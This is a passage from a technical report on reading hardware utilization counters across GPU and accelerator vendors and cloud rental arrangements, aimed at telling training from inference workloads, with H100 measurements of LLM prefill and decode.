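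Some of AMD's metric names are misleading for anyone used to NVIDIA's. GPU_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is the percentage of time the GPU spends processing vector instructions (ordinary arithmetic). NVIDIA's SM activity also counts time when warps are only waiting, so a job that spends most of its time waiting for memory could show near 100% on an NVIDIA GPU and far less on an AMD one. GPU_MMA_ACTIVITY, which AMD has retired, measured the multimedia engines, although MMA commonly stands for matrix multiply-accumulate.

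What a cloud provider can see also depends on how it rents out the machine. A hypervisor is the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, whereas on a bare-metal machine the operating system runs directly on the hardware. AMD marks which basic readings are available in each case:

| Hypervisor and bare metal | Bare metal only |
|---|---|
| Compute-engine and memory-engine activity | Memory in use |
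| Package power (MI300 series) | Total energy consumed |
| Clock speeds, GPU temperature (MI300 series) and memory temperature | Percentages for throttling by power or heat limits (MI300 series) |
| PCIe bandwidth (MI300 series) | Compute-unit occupancy of each process |
| XGMI traffic to neighboring GPUs | Running totals of XGMI data |

A provider reading from the hypervisor can therefore tell whether a GPU is busy, how fast its clock is running and how much power it draws, but not how full its memory is. AMD doesn't mark the GPU_PROF counters as hypervisor or bare metal. According to its *Release Notes*, AMD publishes a separate version of the exporter for hypervisor hosts.

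AMD's partitioned GPUs are harder to monitor than NVIDIA's. AMD SMI has no activity figures for individual partitions, and the exporter reports activity and power only under the first partition. On the MI300 series, an instantaneous reading for each compute core might make up for this, if the operator knows which cores belong to which customer.

### Google TPUs

A tensor processing unit (TPU) contains one or more large cores that Google calls TensorCores. Each is a complete processor core, with vector and scalar units as well as matrix multiply units (MXUs), so it isn't equivalent to an NVIDIA tensor core, despite the similar name.

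Three metrics in Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* are most relevant here. Duty cycle is the percentage of time the chip was processing anything. TensorCore utilization is the number of operations the core performed divided by the number it could have performed in the same period. Memory bandwidth utilization is the bandwidth used as a share of the maximum. There is no metric for power or for traffic on the direct links between TPUs.

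The readings cover very different amounts of time. According to Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library*, the duty cycle is by default an average over five seconds, but the library samples TensorCore utilization for only 10 microseconds in every second, and users can't change this. A single sample may therefore catch the core either fully busy or idle. If a core works at full speed for 40% of the time and idles for the rest, a one-minute average of 60 samples has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. For a five-second average, the standard error is 22 points, which is far too much for a classifier with short windows. These figures assume that the samples fall at random. If each training step takes exactly one second, every sample falls in the same phase of the step, and a longer average doesn't help.

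A developer needs Google's XProf profiler to measure the MXUs alone. Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026) describes a timeline of the cycles in which the MXUs, vector units and scalar units were busy. XProf can also convert raw counts into percentages, and the example in Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026) shows an average MXU bus utilization of 7.3%.

Some of the library's other output is more revealing than any hardware counter. When a job spans several groups of TPUs that communicate over the data center's network, the library reports how long each type of exchange took and how much data it involved. One type is all-reduce, which training jobs use to combine gradients. Seeing it would be a useful hint of training, but not proof, because inference on a model split across chips can use all-reduce too. A debugging module called TPU-Z goes further and shows a fingerprint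 of the running program and the names of its operations. That may be too much disclosure for a monitoring scheme that promises customers not to expose anything about their code.

### Amazon Trainium and Inferentia

Amazon's monitoring tool, neuron-monitor, collects data every five seconds by default, and AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide* includes a configuration that collects it every second. For each of a chip's processors, called NeuronCores, the tool reports a utilization percentage and the number of floating-point operations per second, which NVIDIA's counters don't give directly. A provider could start from that number to add up a customer's computation, although the guide doesn't explain how the software calculates it.

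The tool also reports how many times a model ran and how long each run took. These figures could help classify workloads, because one decode step typically takes milliseconds, while one training step for a large model can take seconds. But they depend on how the developer divides up the program, so they are easier to change than the computation itself.

neuron-monitor has no fields for power, memory bandwidth or links. Power is available from the chip's driver as a share of the maximum, and the value changes only about once a minute, according to Bindplane's *AWS Neuron*, the manual for a third-party monitoring product. First-generation Inferentia chips don't report it at all. At one reading a minute, the rise and fall of power within a training step is invisible.

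Amazon's profiler measures memory bandwidth, the duration of data exchanges between chips, and use of the tensor engine (the NeuronCore's matrix unit), according to AWS's *Summary Viewer*. The profiler separates useful matrix multiplication from transposes, which only rearrange data, and from time when the engine was active but poorly used. NVIDIA's tensor activity metric, by contrast, combines everything that keeps the pipeline active.

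### Intel Gaudi

Intel's Gaudi chips have the least documentation. Hill's *INTEL Habana Labs Qualification Tool (hl-smi) Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a hardware reseller, says the command-line tool hl-smi displays utilization, temperature and memory use. Intel also has an exporter for clusters. Intel's *Prometheus Metric Exporter* explains how to run it and recommends taking a reading every 30 seconds, but doesn't list the metrics it exports.

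Omnia's *Intel Gaudi metrics collected by the Prometheus exporter* lists many of the exporter's metrics without defining them. The list includes power, total energy, clock speed, memory in use and PCIe throughput in each direction. It remains unclear whether an operator can continuously read matrix-unit activity, memory bandwidth or the traffic between Gaudi chips.

### Huawei Ascend

Huawei calls its Ascend chips NPUs (neural processing units), and the processors inside them AI Cores. Its monitoring program, NPU Exporter, reports the AI Cores' percentage usage and clock speed. Huawei's *Prometheus Metrics API* also lists groups of metrics for on-chip memory, PCIe, the network and HCCS, Huawei's link between chips. An operator can turn each group on or off, so two clusters with the same chips may record different data.

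Huawei Cloud collects much of this from its customers' jobs. Its Chinese-language list of ModelArts metrics, *在AOM控制台查看ModelArts所有监控指标*, includes AI Core utilization, memory bandwidth as a share of the maximum, power, temperature, clock speeds and network traffic. But the AI Core figure doesn't separate matrix multiplication from other arithmetic.

ModelArts also labels every job as a notebook, training or inference, according to which part of the service the customer used. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers gather labeled examples to train a classifier, and Huawei Cloud's records are already in that form. The labels wouldn't always be right, since a customer can train a model inside a notebook, but Huawei Cloud could check them against the telemetry.

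The sampling rate may be a problem. On another Huawei service, which rents out whole servers, the monitoring agent takes one reading a minute, and Huawei Cloud's *Using Cloud Eye to Monitor NPU Resources of Lite Server* tells customers not to change that rate.

### Three meanings of utilization

These vendors use "utilization" for at least three quantities. Duty cycle is the share of time the chip was running a program. The share of active cycles is the fraction of cycles in which one unit, such as the matrix unit, was active, regardless of how much work it did in each cycle. The share of peak FLOP/s is the chip's achieved FLOP/s divided by its maximum.

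A hypothetical chip has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s at its maximum clock of 2,000 MHz. It runs a one-second training step at a constant 1,600 MHz. The chip is idle for 0.05 seconds while it waits for data, multiplies matrices for 0.45 seconds, and spends the other 0.50 seconds exchanging gradients and updating weights. The matrices don't quite fit the hardware, so on average they fill 80% of the matrix unit.

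| Definition | Calculation | Result | Metrics of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty cycle | 0.95 s / 1 s | 95% | TPU duty cycle, NeuronCore utilization |
| Share of active cycles | 720 million / 1,600 million cycles | 45% | NVIDIA tensor activity, MXU busy cycles in XProf |
| Share of peak FLOP/s | 0.45 × 0.80 × (1,600 / 2,000) | 29% | TPU TensorCore utilization, Amazon's hardware FLOPs utilization |

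A rule that labels any job above 40% as training would label this job correctly if it used duty cycle or active cycles, but not if it used share of peak. Duty cycle would still be a poor choice, because decode on a busy server can also keep it close to 100%.

The sample output in Google Cloud's *Monitor with tpu-info CLI* shows a similar gap. All four TPU chips have a duty cycle of 100% but TensorCore utilization of about 15%.

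On Amazon's Trainium2 chip, active time and peak speed diverge for a different reason. The tensor engine starts each burst of work at about half its maximum rate and takes about 3 microseconds to reach full speed, which avoids sudden swings in current. If utilization stays below 50% for about 3 microseconds, the limit applies again. A job made up of many short bursts could therefore keep the engine active while getting little more than half its peak throughput.

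Thresholds don't transfer well between chips either. Chatterjee and Nasiri's *Stop Training Blind* suggests that TPU users set an alert for TensorCore utilization below 70% during training. The H100 training jobs in Pedersen and colleagues' study averaged 25% of peak throughput, so a typical one would have triggered the same alert constantly.

The same memory reading can also mean different things on different chips. Google and Huawei Cloud report memory bandwidth as a share of the maximum, while NVIDIA's DRAM activity is a share of cycles and peaks at about 0.8 in practice. A value of 0.75 therefore means that an NVIDIA GPU has almost saturated its memory bandwidth, while a TPU still has a quarter of its theoretical bandwidth unused.

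### Whether a classifier could move to these chips

None of these vendors' documents reports how accurately the counters can distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested their training detector only on NVIDIA GPUs, so its accuracy on other chips is unmeasured. It would at least need new training data for those chips, because the same job produces different counter values on different hardware.

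On some chips the detector would also lack some of its nine inputs. Huawei's software is the closest match. It has counterparts to the seven inputs that don't concern PCIe, and it also reports a group of PCIe metrics. A bare-metal AMD MI300 machine is also close, but AMD doesn't yet report PCIe traffic separately for each direction. Memory in use is also unavailable from an AMD hypervisor.

Google's cloud metrics cover only compute utilization, memory bandwidth and memory in use, so a detector for TPUs would have to work without power readings. That is a serious loss if the optimizer update is as recognizable in a TPU's power draw as Gargiulo and Kulp found it to be in an H200's.

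## Who can read the counters on a rented GPU

Software reads a GPU's counters mainly through the driver, the program that connects the operating system to the chip. On a rented GPU, either the provider or the customer controls the driver, depending on the type of rental. The other party sees only what the one controlling the driver shares, or what the server reports by a separate route.

The separate route is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard with its own memory and network connection. Technicians use it to manage a server remotely. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists temperature and performance counters among the GPU information the BMC can normally reach, but doesn't specify which counters. NVIDIA's power-management software for DGX servers also collects power readings and performance telemetry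 through the BMC, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*.

| Arrangement | Who controls the driver | What the provider sees by default | What needs an agent in the customer's system | What the BMC adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed cluster | Provider | Basic readings, and hardware counters if the provider turns them on | Nothing | Little |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Customer | On some clouds, power, temperature and network traffic | Hardware counters such as tensor activity | Power and temperature, possibly more |
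| Bare metal | Customer | The same | The same | The same |
| Partition of a GPU that the provider manages | Provider | Activity of each partition and of the whole GPU | Nothing | Power and temperature of the whole card |

### Why the counters require administrator rights

By default, NVIDIA's driver lets only administrators read the hardware counters. The restriction began with version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. On its help page for the resulting error, *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, NVIDIA attributes the restriction to a November 2018 security notice, in which it responded to the paper *Rendered Insecure: GPU Side Channel Attacks are Practical*.

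A side-channel attack infers secrets from the side effects of a computation instead of reading the data directly. In one paper, a spy program shared a GPU with its victim and monitored the counters and other resource readings. It could identify which websites a person was viewing and infer details of a neural network that another program was running. Workload classification relies on the same kind of leak.

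The restriction on counter access applies to users within one operating system, so it doesn't determine whether the provider or the customer has access. Someone who rents a whole virtual machine (VM) is usually its administrator and can lift the restriction. *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* (Kambli, 2026) gives instructions for customers of the cloud company Crusoe. A customer who rents only a container depends on the host's administrator, because containers share the host's driver. The administrator has to enable access for everyone or start the container with extra rights.

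Starting with driver version R610, an administrator can let a particular user or group read the counters for the whole device, or only those for the user's own programs. In principle, a monitoring agent could therefore read device-wide counters without full control of the machine. The administrator can't limit this to one GPU, but the permission doesn't give users access to any GPU they couldn't already use.

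### Managed clusters

In a managed cluster, the provider runs the operating system and the driver, and customers submit jobs or containers. The provider can read every available counter without the customer's help, but providers differ in what they collect by default.

Alibaba Cloud's container service collects some of the hardware counters by default. On several GPU types, including the T4 and A10, this can stop a customer's profiler from working. Alibaba Cloud therefore tells customers to turn off the conflicting metrics while they profile (*Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods*, 2025). Turning them off is reasonable for performance tuning, but anyone using the counters for policy monitoring would have to treat the resulting gaps in the data as suspicious.

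NVIDIA Run:ai, software for sharing a GPU cluster among many jobs, leaves the hardware counters off until an administrator configures the DCGM exporter, enables aggregation and then changes a setting, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*. Run:ai then groups the readings by GPU, by server, by pod (a set of containers that run together) and by workload. Grouping by workload is valuable for classification because it shows which readings belong together, even though one training job can span hundreds of GPUs and a single server can run several unrelated jobs.

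### What NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA's service for monitoring large numbers of GPU machines. Its agent runs inside the operating system, so whoever controls that system has to install it. That is the provider in a managed cluster and the customer in most other rentals.

The agent collects most of the DCGM counters, along with clock speeds, temperatures, memory in use and hardware errors. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* gives a reason for each item:

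| Reading | NVIDIA's reason for collecting it |
|---|---|
| Tensor activity | To analyze deep-learning kernels and check that software libraries use the tensor cores |
| Integer tensor activity | To tune inference with quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits |
| FP64 activity | To study scientific programs and plan capacity for them |
| DRAM activity | To recognize jobs limited by memory bandwidth |
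| NVLink traffic | To measure how multi-GPU jobs use the links and find imbalances |
| Total energy | To find out which workloads or tenants use the most power |

These reasons concern performance, capacity and cost, but some of them also link a counter to a type of work: integer tensor activity to inference, and FP64 activity to scientific computing. NVIDIA offers these links as guidance for engineers and gives no error rates. It links 16-bit tensor activity to both training and inference, so that link does not distinguish between the two, which is the distinction that matters most for policy.

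The agent also records details that identify each machine but not the job running on it, such as its public and private IP addresses, its driver version and the serial number of every GPU. The details include the time of the last boot, which would help an inspector who adds up computation from DCGM's running totals, because a restart resets those totals.

### Virtual machines with a whole GPU

With GPU pass-through, the provider assigns an entire physical GPU to one customer's VM, and only the driver inside that VM uses it. The host attaches the GPU to a stub driver, which hides it from the host's operating system (NVIDIA operations guide, 2025). If the normal driver were installed on the host and took control of the GPU, the customer couldn't use it, so the provider can't just run DCGM on the host.

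This practical barrier doesn't guarantee security, because the hypervisor on an ordinary VM can still read the customer's memory. Doing so would be far more intrusive than collecting counters, however.

Nebius, a cloud company that specializes in AI, collects GPU metrics automatically through a monitoring agent that it installs inside every new customer VM. The metrics it lists include all nine inputs of Rahman and Tajdari's training detector, plus NVLink traffic, but not SM, tensor or DRAM activity. Nebius's dashboard refreshes every 15 seconds by default, whereas Rahman and Tajdari took a reading every second, so the same inputs might not give the same accuracy. The customer can log in to the VM and manage the agent, for example by disabling its updates or going back to an older version.

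Crusoe collects more, but only after the customer installs its agent. Crusoe's *VM Telemetry* lists SM activity, SM occupancy, tensor activity, DRAM activity, and PCIe and NVLink traffic. The company takes readings every 60 seconds and keeps them for 30 days. A classifier that uses one-minute windows would have one reading per decision.

Crusoe also estimates 16-bit throughput by multiplying tensor activity by the GPU's theoretical maximum, without the clock correction that Pedersen and colleagues found necessary. In NVIDIA's A100 test, where tensor activity was 0.93, Crusoe's method would give 290 TFLOP/s, about 15% more than the 253 that the GPU achieved.

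abhijithmp and Ketkar's *GCE GPU monitoring guide* describes two kinds of metrics on Google Cloud. Google collects out-of-band metrics at the infrastructure layer, while an agent collects in-band metrics inside the customer's operating system. The out-of-band metrics need no agent, but Google offers them only for certain GPU machines that customers have reserved, and not for spot VMs, which are cheaper machines that Google can reclaim at any time.

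Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* lists the GPU performance metrics available this way: the total time the GPU was busy, SM utilization, power, temperature, and how far the GPU is from its temperature limit. It doesn't list tensor activity or DRAM activity. Google's only explanation of SM utilization is that a non-zero value means the SMs are in use, so it's unclear whether this metric matches DCGM's SM activity.

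The network metrics may be more informative. On most of these machines, Google counts the bytes sent within a group of neighboring machines and the bytes sent between groups. A training run that exchanges gradients across thousands of GPUs should produce heavy traffic both within and between groups. Heavy traffic wouldn't prove that a job was training, but a customer would struggle to run a large distributed job without it.

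According to Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*, a customer who wants the DCGM counters has to run Google's Ops Agent in the VM and set up a receiver, which reads them every 60 seconds by default. Google has already configured the collection on GPU machines in its managed Kubernetes service.

Google's software can also record telemetry from NCCL, the NVIDIA library that GPUs use to exchange data during distributed jobs. According to abhijithmp and Ketkar, this collection is on by default, and they use it to find servers that are slowing a job down. Customers can also report how much time a job spends on productive work. Google Cloud's example of such work is a forward or backward pass during training, and a customer who reports this in effect tells Google that the job is a training run.

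### Bare-metal rentals

On a bare-metal machine, the customer installs the operating system and controls the driver directly. Some providers offer a monitoring agent, as Huawei Cloud does for the whole servers it rents out, but the customer can normally remove it. The customer therefore gets the AMD readings that are available only on bare metal, and the provider gets them only if the customer shares them.

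The provider still controls the equipment outside the operating system, including the BMC and the network. The guide by abhijithmp and Ketkar also applies to bare-metal machines with supported GPUs, which suggests Google can collect its out-of-band metrics there too. On its A4X clusters, Google Cloud also reads the network switches' counts of bytes entering and leaving each port.

A provider that relies on these sources would know how much power each GPU draws and how much data the servers exchange, but probably not whether the tensor cores are busy, unless the BMC reports that counter. Heim and colleagues expect that providers already have most of the necessary information. This is therefore more likely to be true for managed clusters than for bare metal.

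### Partitioned and virtual GPUs

When a provider splits a GPU with MIG and rents out the partitions, it normally keeps control of the driver. NVIDIA requires administrative access to create the partitions, and the provider can read each one's activity through DCGM without an agent in the customer's container. If a customer rents a whole GPU in a VM and partitions it for its own users, the provider has the same access to the counters as with any other passed-through GPU.

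A virtual GPU (vGPU) is another way to share a chip. NVIDIA software on the host divides one physical GPU among several VMs, so the provider has its own driver and should at least be able to read the whole GPU's state. Assigning those readings to individual customers is harder when the VMs take turns on the same SMs, because a one-second average may cover work from several VMs. Power readings are also hard to assign under either sharing method, because the sensor measures the whole card.

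### Confidential computing

Confidential computing isolates and encrypts a customer's VM so that even a provider with full control of the host can't read its data. NVIDIA supports it on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. In the full mode, called CC-On, both generations disable their performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. As a result, the customer can't read the counters either. DCGM relies on the same counters, so its readings of tensor and DRAM activity should be unavailable too.

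The BMC doesn't provide a way around this, because in confidential mode the GPU blocks every management path that could reach the customer's data and limits the others to anonymous information about the card's health. Some basic readings are probably still available inside the VM, since NVIDIA's operations guide mentions using nvidia-smi to change a setting in this mode. The customer would have to pass those readings on.

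A separate mode called CC-DevTools keeps the encryption but allows access to the counters, so developers can tune their programs. GPUs in this mode fail attestation, the check that a GPU is genuine and correctly configured, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). If a regulator required customers to use this mode, they would lose the usual proof that the provider can't read their data, which is the main reason to use confidential computing.

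Large-scale training was still difficult to do confidentially in late 2025. NVIDIA's August release allowed only one GPU per VM in CC-On mode, a limit NVIDIA described as temporary. A different mode, Protected PCIe, lets one VM use eight Hopper GPUs, but it leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted and, like CC-On, doesn't support profiling tools. Neither mode supports GPUDirect RDMA, which speeds up exchanges between servers by letting network cards move data directly to and from GPU memory. MIG also doesn't work with confidential computing.

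Inference is much easier to run in confidential mode. When NVIDIA served a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the mode barely reduced throughput once the server was running steadily. Companies that serve models could therefore adopt it with little slowdown, and their providers would then have no hardware counters to confirm that the GPUs were only doing inference.

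## Serving language models on an H100

The two phases of language-model inference produce very different counter readings on a machine where the counters can be read. Siavashi and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured the difference in September 2026 on a single H100 NVL. They used vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, to run three dense models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B) and one mixture-of-experts model (Qwen3-30B-A3B). The mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only 8 of the 128 small sub-networks in each layer.

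The researchers profiled 104 configurations, each a combination of model, phase, prompt length and batch size. Prompts ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, and batches from one to eight requests. In 52 configurations the GPU processed whole prompts (cold prefill), in 12 it processed prompts that were almost entirely cached (warm prefill), and in 40 it processed single new tokens (decode). Nsight Compute measured each kernel separately after at least three warm-up rounds.

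The main result is compute throughput. This is the speed of the busiest pipeline inside the SMs as a share of its maximum, scaled down if the kernel leaves some SMs empty. The table covers the large matrix multiplications in each layer.

| | Cold prefill | Warm prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean compute throughput of the whole chip | 92.0% | 22.6% | 7.9% |
| Share of warps' waiting time due to memory | 19–36% | 72–83% | 70–84% |
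| Warps resident on each SM | 8.9–9.5 | 8.8–9.5 | 8.8–9.5 |

The GPU was busy during decode, with memory throughput averaging about 64% of the maximum. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) profiled vLLM on older A100s and found the same split, with higher SM utilization in prefill and higher memory bandwidth in decode.

The contrast between prefill and decode is weaker for the mixture-of-experts model. The kernel that runs its experts had a compute reading of 31.6% in cold prefill and 20.5% in decode. Many recent models use this design, so the gap on many real servers is probably smaller than the one between 92.0% and 7.9%.

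### Why decode waits for memory

*Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (2026) observed a vLLM server from outside and confirmed, on a desktop chip, that each decode step reads nearly all of a dense model's weights. The server was running Mistral 7B, which has 13.50 GiB of weights, and the GPU read 13.47 GiB per token. The 13.47 GiB includes the KV cache for 1,510 earlier tokens but excludes the unused part of the token embedding table.

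Siavashi and colleagues measured 5.27 milliseconds per token for Llama-3-8B on the H100 NVL. Reading the weights takes at least 4.1 milliseconds of that, so even infinitely fast arithmetic could save at most about 1.2 milliseconds.

The roofline model also fixes the relationship between the two kinds of utilization. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives it as:

compute utilization / bandwidth utilization = arithmetic intensity / balance point

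The paper's example is decode for 64 requests on an H20, an NVIDIA GPU with a balance point of 74 FLOP per byte. The work performs about 11 FLOP per byte, so when it uses 80% of memory bandwidth, compute utilization is only 12%, and tuning the arithmetic cannot raise it.

The ratio of tensor activity to DRAM activity could help classify workloads. If a server is idle half the time, both figures fall by half, but their ratio stays the same. The ratio should therefore be a steadier sign of decode than either figure alone, although changes in clock speed and the padding described below distort it.

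### Larger batches

In a separate set of runs, Siavashi and colleagues raised the batch size to 32. For Qwen3-14B, the compute reading for the large matrix multiplications rose from about 12% with one request to 71.9% with 32, and the time per token fell from 10.10 to 2.38 milliseconds. Llama-3-8B reached 51.7%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 34.4%.

The Qwen3-14B run can't have processed 32 unrelated requests at once, because they wouldn't have fit in the card's 94 GB of memory. Each token in that model's KV cache takes 160 KB, so 32 prompts of 16,384 tokens would need about 86 GB, plus roughly 30 GB for the weights. The requests probably shared cached text, or vLLM ran fewer of them at a time. The high reading is still plausible, because Qwen3-32B reached 72.6% with 32 prompts of 2,048 tokens, which do fit.

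Memory capacity often keeps batches small. Qwen3-32B's weights occupy 62 GB, which leaves room for 32 requests only if each has fewer than about 3,000 tokens. With 16,384-token prompts, only four requests fit, and the compute reading was 23.8%.

Batching also helps less with attention, the part of each layer that uses information from earlier tokens, because every request normally has its own KV cache. Attention took 10.5% of Qwen3-14B's decode time with one request and 49.5% with 32. *SLIM* (2026) found that attention in Mistral-7B saturated the memory bandwidth once the requests together held enough tokens. But in the KTH runs, attention warps waited mainly for fixed delays and for each other rather than for memory. If the KTH requests shared cached text, that could explain part of the difference.

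### Padded rows

On the H100, the matrix instruction for 16-bit numbers works on blocks of 64 rows. In decode, a batch of eight requests fills only eight rows, and the GPU pads the other 56 with zeros. The counters record the padded instruction as full work. Siavashi and colleagues conclude that the compute reading overstates useful arithmetic by a factor of 8 for a batch of eight and 64 for a single request.

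Their example is one multiplication in Llama-3-8B with a batch of one. The reading was 9.5% on the SMs that the kernel used, and it used 96 of the 132:

9.5% × 96/132 = 6.9% of the whole chip

Only one row in 64 held real data:

6.9% × 1/64 = 0.11% of peak, or about 0.9 TFLOP/s

Padding does inflate the reading, but the measured speed of the whole model suggests a smaller factor, roughly 22. An 8-billion-weight model needs about 16 billion FLOP to generate one token. Doing that in 5.27 milliseconds requires about 3 TFLOP/s, or 0.36% of peak, whereas the average reading during decode is 7.9%.

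At batch 32 the discrepancy is reversed. Qwen3-32B took 0.98 milliseconds per token, or about 65 TFLOP/s, which is 8% of peak, while the compute reading was 72.6%. Half-empty blocks would explain only a factor of two, because even with the padding included, the tensor cores would have been active only about 16% of the time. The rest is probably because Nsight Compute reports the busiest pipeline in the SM, which may not be the tensor-core pipeline at this batch size.

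Direct measurement of the tensor cores also gives a figure below 72%. *HAWK* (2026) profiled decode with a batch of 32 requests and found 35% tensor-core utilization and 62% memory utilization in one of the large matrix multiplications. For attention, the figures were 22% and 37%. DCGM's tensor activity metric would therefore probably show a much larger difference between prefill and decode at this batch size than the KTH readings do.

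The padding matters most when using the counters to estimate total computation, because Pedersen and colleagues' formula for converting tensor activity into FLOP/s counts the empty rows as work. A provider would need to know the batch size to correct for this, and the counters don't show it. Training and long prompts are largely unaffected because their matrices have thousands of rows.

### Two figures for occupancy

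The same kernel's occupancy can be 12% or 95%, depending on which maximum it is measured against. The main attention kernel in the KTH decode runs kept an average of 7.6 warps on each SM. Measured against the hardware limit of 64 warps, its occupancy was 12%.

But this kernel could never have filled the SM with warps. It runs in blocks of 256 threads, and each thread reserves 256 registers, the small storage slots for the numbers it is working on. One block therefore needs all 65,536 of the SM's registers, so only one block fits at a time. A block of 256 threads is eight warps, so 7.6 warps is 95% of the maximum for this kernel.

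DCGM's SM occupancy is measured against the hardware limit, so it would read about 0.12 for this kernel. An operator might think the GPU was almost empty, even though the kernel had used every register. The large matrix multiplications have a similar limit of 12 warps and kept about nine resident in all three phases, so occupancy is almost no help in identifying which phase is running.

### Which DCGM counters would show the contrast

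All the KTH figures come from Nsight Compute, not DCGM. Nsight Compute users commonly call the compute figure "SM utilization", but it has little to do with DCGM's SM activity, which also counts waiting warps. The table shows what DCGM should report for a server that is continuously busy with one phase.

| DCGM reading | Cold prefill | Decode with small batches | Separates the phases? |
|---|---|---|---|
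| Tensor activity | High | Low | Yes |
| DRAM activity | Mostly moderate | High | Yes |
| SM activity | Near 1 | About 0.6 to 1 | Poorly |
| SM occupancy | About 0.14 | About 0.14 | No |
| Graphics engine activity | Near 1 | Near 1 | No |

SM activity stays high during decode because the matrix kernels run on 80 to 132 of the 132 SMs, and the attention kernel runs on all of them. NVML's GPU utilization would be near 100% in both prefill and decode, so without the hardware counters, an observer would have to rely mainly on power draw to tell them apart.

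DCGM readings from real servers support the first row of the table. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 405 serving runs on A100s, H100s and H200s, polling DCGM every 100 milliseconds. Prefill appeared as a short interval of high tensor activity and high power, and decode as a longer interval with less of both.

Those traces also show that inference can be periodic. In some runs, the test program kept a fixed number of requests in progress. The requests started together and finished at about the same time, and then the next group started, so the power rose and fell with a period close to the duration of one request. A classifier that treated any regular cycle as a sign of training could mislabel such a server. Real users don't arrive in synchronized groups, but a company that processes a large batch of documents overnight might produce a similar pattern.

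More requests, longer prompts and larger models raised power draw only until the GPU reached its limit. After that, extra work slowed requests without increasing power. Average power is therefore a poor indicator of the type of work a heavily loaded server is doing.

### Cached prompts and mixed batches

The warm-prefill result is from an extreme case in which the KTH researchers cached more than 99% of each prompt, so the GPU processed at most 16 new tokens per request. The matrices were nearly as small as in decode, and the compute reading was 8–11% at the smallest test size.

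Real requests can have similar cache rates but far more new text. *TraceLab* (2026) collected traces from coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and test software over many steps. The cache supplied 95.7% of the prompt tokens overall. At the median, a step had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new prompt tokens and 214 output tokens.

By the roofline formula for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, 875 rows give an intensity of about 613 FLOP per byte, well above the H100 NVL's balance point of 214. The matrix multiplications for a typical step should therefore be compute-bound, even though almost the whole prompt is cached. The number of new tokens predicts the hardware's behavior better than the percentage of the prompt that is cached. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) puts the threshold for compute-bound prefill on an H100 at roughly 256 tokens.

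Servers can also process prompt tokens and decode tokens in the same round. This uses arithmetic capacity that decode would leave idle, but makes the two phases harder to tell apart. *ConfluxServe* (2026) tested this approach with Qwen3-14B on an H100. Adding about 1,000 prompt tokens to a round of decode raised compute utilization from 16% to 75% and kept the delay between output tokens within 50 milliseconds. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, the server could add about 2,200 prompt tokens and reach 90% utilization.

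A server that always mixes its batches this way might never show the low tensor activity typical of decode. Its operator would have an ordinary commercial reason to mix them, so unusually high tensor activity wouldn't suggest an attempt to disguise the workload.

### Live traffic

The share of time spent in each phase depends on what users ask for. In the A100 study, Wang and colleagues varied the prompt length for Qwen2.5-7B while keeping the output at 128 tokens. Decode took most of the time for short prompts, but prefill took more once prompts exceeded about 2,000 tokens. A server could thus spend most of its time in prefill when summarizing long documents and in decode when writing stories from short instructions.

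*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the requests of eight agent applications and replayed them at different rates on a server with two H100 NVLs. Reading the tensor-core and memory counters every 20 milliseconds through CUPTI, NVIDIA's programming interface for profilers, lengthened each round of decode by less than 0.1%. Hardware counters can therefore be read five times as often as DCGM's 100-millisecond minimum interval allows without noticeably slowing the server.

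At low request rates, decode accounted for 60–98% of the time users waited. As the load on one general-purpose agent increased from 14.4 to 16.8 requests per minute, approaching the server's limit, tensor-core utilization rose by 55% while memory-bandwidth utilization fell by 16%, although one would expect both to rise.

The cause was a lack of space for the KV cache. While an agent waited for a tool such as a web search, the server discarded its cached text to make room for other requests. When the agent returned, the GPU had to process the same text again. For the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, the share of prompt tokens found in the cache fell from 91% to below 4% as the load increased. The repeated prefill kept the tensor cores busy and interrupted decode, which would otherwise have used the memory more fully.

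The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. DeerFlow, a research agent, put the current time at the start of every prompt. A cache can reuse text only up to the first difference, so it supplied less than 1% of the prompt tokens. Removing the timestamp raised that share to about 30% at low load.

The model and hardware stayed the same in these cases. A classifier trained on a lightly loaded server could therefore make errors when traffic grows or a customer edits a prompt. To avoid this, its labeled examples of inference should cover overloaded servers and several cache hit rates.

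### Prefill and decode on separate GPUs

Many large services avoid interference between prefill and decode by running them on separate GPUs. One GPU processes the prompt (prefill) and sends the resulting KV cache to another, which generates the answer (decode). Each GPU then runs one phase almost continuously. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) found that decode kept memory bandwidth near its peak throughout, whereas prefill reached the peak only briefly.

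Yan, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference*, measured the power of this arrangement with Qwen3-32B on H200s. They fitted a simple model in which power rises in a straight line with load until it reaches a maximum. Its predictions for total GPU power were within 3% of the measurements on average. The model gives these values:

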